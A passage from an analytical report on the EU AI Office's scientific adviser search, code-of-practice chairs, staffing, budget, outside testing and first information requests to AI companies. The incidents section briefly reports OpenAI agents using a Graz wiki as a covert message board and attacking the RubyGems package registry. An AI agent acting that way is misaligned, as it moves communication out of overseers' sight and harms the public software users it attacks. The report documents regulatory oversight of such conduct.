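Their argument was mainly about recruitment. The adviser would shape the Office's hiring, and good scientists are more likely to join an organisation if a scientist they respect is already there, so a weak appointment would lead to weaker ones later. They thought it highly unlikely that the EU institutions already employed anyone suitable, because such a person could earn a six- or seven-figure salary at a leading AI company. Britain had shown that governments could recruit from outside. Less than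 three months after its founding, the UK's AI Safety Institute had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies.

Petropoulos and Reddel also suggested that if the Commission's internal rules excluded external scientists, as some people suspected, the Office might have to limit itself to regulation. Promoting AI would then fall to a new body, like the "CERN for AI" that Ursula von der Leyen had proposed in July. This part of their argument is less convincing. Splitting the two tasks might reduce the conflict between them, but the regulator would still have to judge whether a model is dangerous, and would still lack the scientist to help. Petropoulos and Reddel conceded that the change would not alter the fundamentals.

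The Commission found no one suitable inside the EU institutions to be the AI Office's lead scientific adviser and opened the post to outsiders, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*. It took applications in November and December 2024. The post was still empty in May 2025 despite "dozens of applications", a senior official told Kroet in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*.

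Nationality seems to have narrowed the choice. The Commission said it would prefer a candidate from a European country. It had reason to be careful, because in 2023 it had picked an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, a post with a say in penalties for large technology companies. She withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The Commission said during that affair that EU institutions may employ other nationals under certain conditions, so Transformer overstated the rule when it reported that everyone who works at the Commission must be a European citizen. The obstacle was therefore at least partly political, and pay and slow procedures added to it.

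The post eventually went to Alessandro Abate, a professor of verification and control at Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* says he was appointed as the EU was beginning to enforce key provisions of the Act, which suggests a date of August 2026 or later, about two years after the post was created. Abate studies how to check that systems whose behaviour involves chance will stay within set limits, and how to keep them there. The Office faces a similar problem with AI models. He is the kind of outside scientist Petropoulos and Reddel had asked for, but he arrived too late to guide the drafting of the code or the Office's preparations for enforcement.

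On 5 November 2026 the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page still listed Abate as one of the panel's 60 members, though the list may be out of date. If it is accurate, he ought to leave the panel, because its members should be able to warn the Office from outside and he is the Office's chief scientist.

These two searches are the best evidence that the Commission was right to appoint Sioli quickly. If it had looked for an outside director at the same pace, the Office might have had no permanent head when the Act entered into force, or even when the rules for general-purpose models began to apply. But the Commission largely caused the delays itself. It spent the first months looking for a scientist where it was unlikely to find one, and then took more than a year and a half after applications closed to fill the post.

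### The chairs of the code of practice

While it lacked a scientific adviser, the Office relied on outside experts to chair the drafting of the code of practice. The chairs led the discussions and decided how to turn comments from some 1,000 participants into a text. On 24 September 2024, about a week before the work was due to start, *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that three MEPs were questioning how the Commission was choosing them. Thierry Breton, the commissioner who had signed the Decision, had resigned eight days earlier, and this change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the process.

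The Commission appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs for four working groups that month. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Matthias Samwald, an Austrian AI researcher, chaired the group on identifying and assessing risks. Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch MEP, chaired the group on how companies govern risk internally. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor, co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright.

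Bengio was the sort of internationally known expert that the MEPs had described in April, and his Canadian nationality was no obstacle. However, the chairs led working groups temporarily and did not join the Office's staff. It is much easier to persuade a famous scientist to take such a role than to move to Brussels as an official. The MEPs' worry about the procedure was still reasonable, since the chairs had more influence over the wording of the code than any other participant, and model providers later had private workshops with them.

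Four of the thirteen now sit on the scientific panel: Bengio, Samwald and two of the vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard. They know better than almost anyone what the code's commitments mean, which is useful when the Office has to decide whether a company has kept them. But they may be less inclined to notice where the code is too weak.

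## Does it have the staff and technical skill to supervise AI companies?

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, of whom about 40 work in the unit that evaluates the most capable models. They can question AI companies and, with outside help, test some models, but they are probably too few to check most of what the companies tell them. In the four months after its enforcement powers began, the Office sent several rounds of formal questions. By 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings or fines.

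### Money from an existing programme

Under Article 8 of the Decision, the Commission set up the Office with existing staff and money from the Digital Europe Programme, without asking for more. In January 2024 the Commission told member states that the Office would have its own line in the programme's budget, following a joint statement by Parliament and Council. The line would cover administration, operations and staff, which the Commission estimated at 100 full-time posts.

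The programme was meant for projects in areas such as supercomputing and cybersecurity. Kroet reports in *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* that Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the countries that asked how the Commission would redistribute the money and wanted reassurance that the Office would have enough staff. The Commission replied that it was not counting on extra money in the EU's budget for 2021 to 2027. It can therefore enlarge the Office before 2028 only by taking posts or money from other work.

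Transformer, citing the Centre for Future Generations, puts the Office's budget at €46.5 million and compares it with the £100 million Britain's AI Security Institute started with. If the €46.5 million is the money in the new budget line, it has to cover salaries as well as testing. A staff of 100 costing €100,000 each would use €10 million a year before any spending on model evaluations. The gap with Britain is a little smaller than it looks because DG CONNECT was already paying some of the Office's officials.

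### How many people work there

The published staff numbers refer to different groups, and some are plans.

| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | About 100 | Planned posts in the whole Office, 80 for recruits from elsewhere and 20 for transfers within the Commission |
| May 2024 | 140 | Planned staff of the whole Office, with some 80 still to recruit |
| Mid-2025 | Over 100 | Staff in post in the whole Office |
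| Autumn 2025 | Over 125 | Staff in post in the whole Office, with 35 more planned by the end of the year |
| 2026, before August | Over 140 | Staff in post in the whole Office, including over 40 in the AI safety unit |
| 28 July 2026 | 36 | Staff of the unit that evaluates models |
| 31 July 2026 | 38 | "Additional" staff to monitor AI companies |

These numbers overlap, so they can't be added up. Henna Virkkunen gave the figure of 140 in a reply to the Polish MEP Piotr Müller. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, it includes the 40 people in the safety unit. The 36 people Stan counted in July were almost certainly the staff of the same unit. A few may have left between the two counts, or the counts may treat temporary staff differently.

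AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) presents 36 officials as the entire EU-level staff enforcing the AI Act. That figure is too low because it leaves out the Regulation and Compliance unit, which works on investigations and sanctions.

ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the 38 staff as an expansion of the Office. If they were all new, the Office would now have about 180 staff. But 38 is very close to 36, so the story may have presented the existing safety unit as a new team. The Commission's last total, over 140, is safer to use.

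The Office also seems to have missed its hiring target. The 35 recruits planned for late 2025 would have brought its staff to about 160, but in 2026 Virkkunen still put the number at "more than 140". Most of the Office's six units fund or promote AI, so many of those employees don't supervise AI companies.

### Why hiring was slow

Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring technical staff. In 2025 Transformer found the Office advertising salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. That is decent pay for an academic, but technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the EU's rigid pay scales make it hard to attract people from the private sector.

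In 2024 the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for the Office in two rounds. It advertised the jobs for contract agents, who work for a fixed term and lack the security of permanent officials. This was a strange choice, because job security is one of the few things a public administration can offer recruits that an AI company can't.

Hiring also takes several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants strict enforcement. The usual requirement that staff be EU citizens and pressure to balance the 27 nationalities both narrow the field. Baneth thinks this balance is an unspoken political wish rather than a rule. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said Europe has few such experts, and many of them move to the United States or prefer cities like London, Paris and Amsterdam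 to Brussels.

The British institute hired much faster. By August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs and pay them more than is usual in the civil service. It was also free of much of the government's bureaucracy from the start. At least two people left the AI Office to join it in 2025.

Britain's institute has no AI law to enforce, so it can concentrate on research, while the AI Office also needs lawyers and administrators. This explains some of the difference in technical staff, but not the AI Office's slow hiring. Both bodies recruit from much the same small group of people, and the British example suggests that a government can hire them if it changes its usual rules.

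The Office has nevertheless hired some good people, and it seems to be short of staff more than of skill. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz left the British institute for Brussels. Virkkunen told Müller that most of the safety unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity.

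### How many would be enough

Axel Voss complained in December 2024 that the team working on the code of practice was too small. He also argued that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 people.

The think tank Pour Demain later recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports that the think tank compared the Office's projected staff and budget with the enforcement work ahead and found them inadequate. According to AI Founders, eight think tanks and dozens of experts made the same request in an open letter.

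Both proposals concern only supervision, so they should be compared with the Office's two supervisory units rather than the whole Office. If the compliance unit is about as large as the safety unit, the two have about 80 people in total, which is half of what Pour Demain wants and well under half of Voss's number. Kroet noted that in early 2024 the Commission was building a team of over 100 full-time staff for its laws on online platforms and digital markets. Compared with that team, the critics' numbers are high but not unreasonable.

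The number of staff the Office needs depends largely on how much it wants to verify for itself. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises another open letter, in which Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check these claims, for example about the computing power a company has used or the results of its safety tests. Eighty people could read many test reports, but repeating the tests takes engineers, computers and access to the models.

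### More work under the Digital Omnibus

The Office's job has meanwhile grown. In 2025 Transformer reported that the Office had well over 100 responsibilities. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 gave it more AI systems to supervise, including those inside very large online platforms and search engines.

This work differs from supervising models because the Office now has to check how finished products treat their users, and it has many more of them to check. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and providers have had to mark AI-generated images, sound and text so that software can recognise them, though older systems had until December to comply. The Omnibus also banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, according to 高. The Office also has to read the complaints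 and tips that arrive through three channels it has opened, one for the public, one for companies that build on others' models, and one for whistleblowers.

Christoph warned in May, when the Omnibus was still a proposal, that the extra tasks would make the shortage worse. The exceptions in the final text limit the extra work a little, and the delay to the duties for high-risk systems gives the Office more time to prepare guidance on them. But the Office also has to support national authorities, many of which are behind schedule. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact.

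### Help from outside, and the Mythos question

The Office can get help with testing. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, covering risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical and biological weapons. The Decision also requires the Office to work on testing with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, hosted by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also supports DG CONNECT.

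The Commission can get around its pay scales by using contractors, who can pay their experts what they like. Contracts are less useful once a company disputes a contractor's results. Officials still have to choose the tests, judge whether the findings are sound and defend them against the company's scientists.

Anthropic's Mythos, a model with dangerous hacking abilities, raised the issue before the Office had its powers. Müller asked Virkkunen how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on them. Virkkunen replied that from August 2026 companies would have to grant access where necessary. At the time, the Commission could only ask for access, which Anthropic had offered to ENISA.

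*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 10 September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is progress, and ENISA is a sensible choice for a model whose main danger is hacking. But the Commission's list of systemic risks also includes harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents. ENISA can't assess most of these, so the Office needs its own staff or contractors for them.

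### Finding out about incidents

In July 2026, Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post. But OpenAI did notify the EU of the hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Both accounts can be true if the notice came after the blog post, or if the Commission didn't pass it on to MEPs.

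On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", yet Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks before the public confirmation.

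On 11 September researchers published details of an attack in May by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a public collection of software packages. Regnier said the same day that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

More staff would help the Office examine incident reports quickly and notice when one is vague. The Office would still depend on companies, whistleblowers and outside researchers, like those who uncovered the RubyGems attack, for information about companies' private tests.

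### From the first requests to possible proceedings

The Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August 2026. The date comes from Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, and it fits Euractiv's report of 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) gives the date as 29 August, which seems to be when Virkkunen publicly confirmed the requests.

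Reports of who received the questions differ partly because there were two sets. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen said these were developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A smaller number, including developers of the most advanced models, received questions about safety. The Commission asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the way their models are used after release.

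OpenAI and Anthropic were probably not among the August recipients, although Huxiu names them. The Commission published no list, and the requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the Office, as Cornelißen reports. OpenAI and Anthropic were in contact and had handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office judged these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates these requests to October.

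The August requests were a sensible start for a small staff. It takes little technical skill to see that a company has not published a mandatory document, and the Office can use the answers to decide where to look next. Mätzler found the questions more demanding than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests and thought the Office had prepared well. This praise is useful because Mätzler is a lawyer who advises companies on such requests, but a lawyer in that position also has little reason to call them easy.

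In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which suggests that at least some Commission staff are following the research.

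The next step may depend more on legal than technical expertise. Legal experts doubt that the Act covers the incidents at the two companies, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission's case would be stronger if a model involved was already on sale in the EU, because the exemption ends when a model reaches the market.

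According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet announced any compulsory evaluation of a model.
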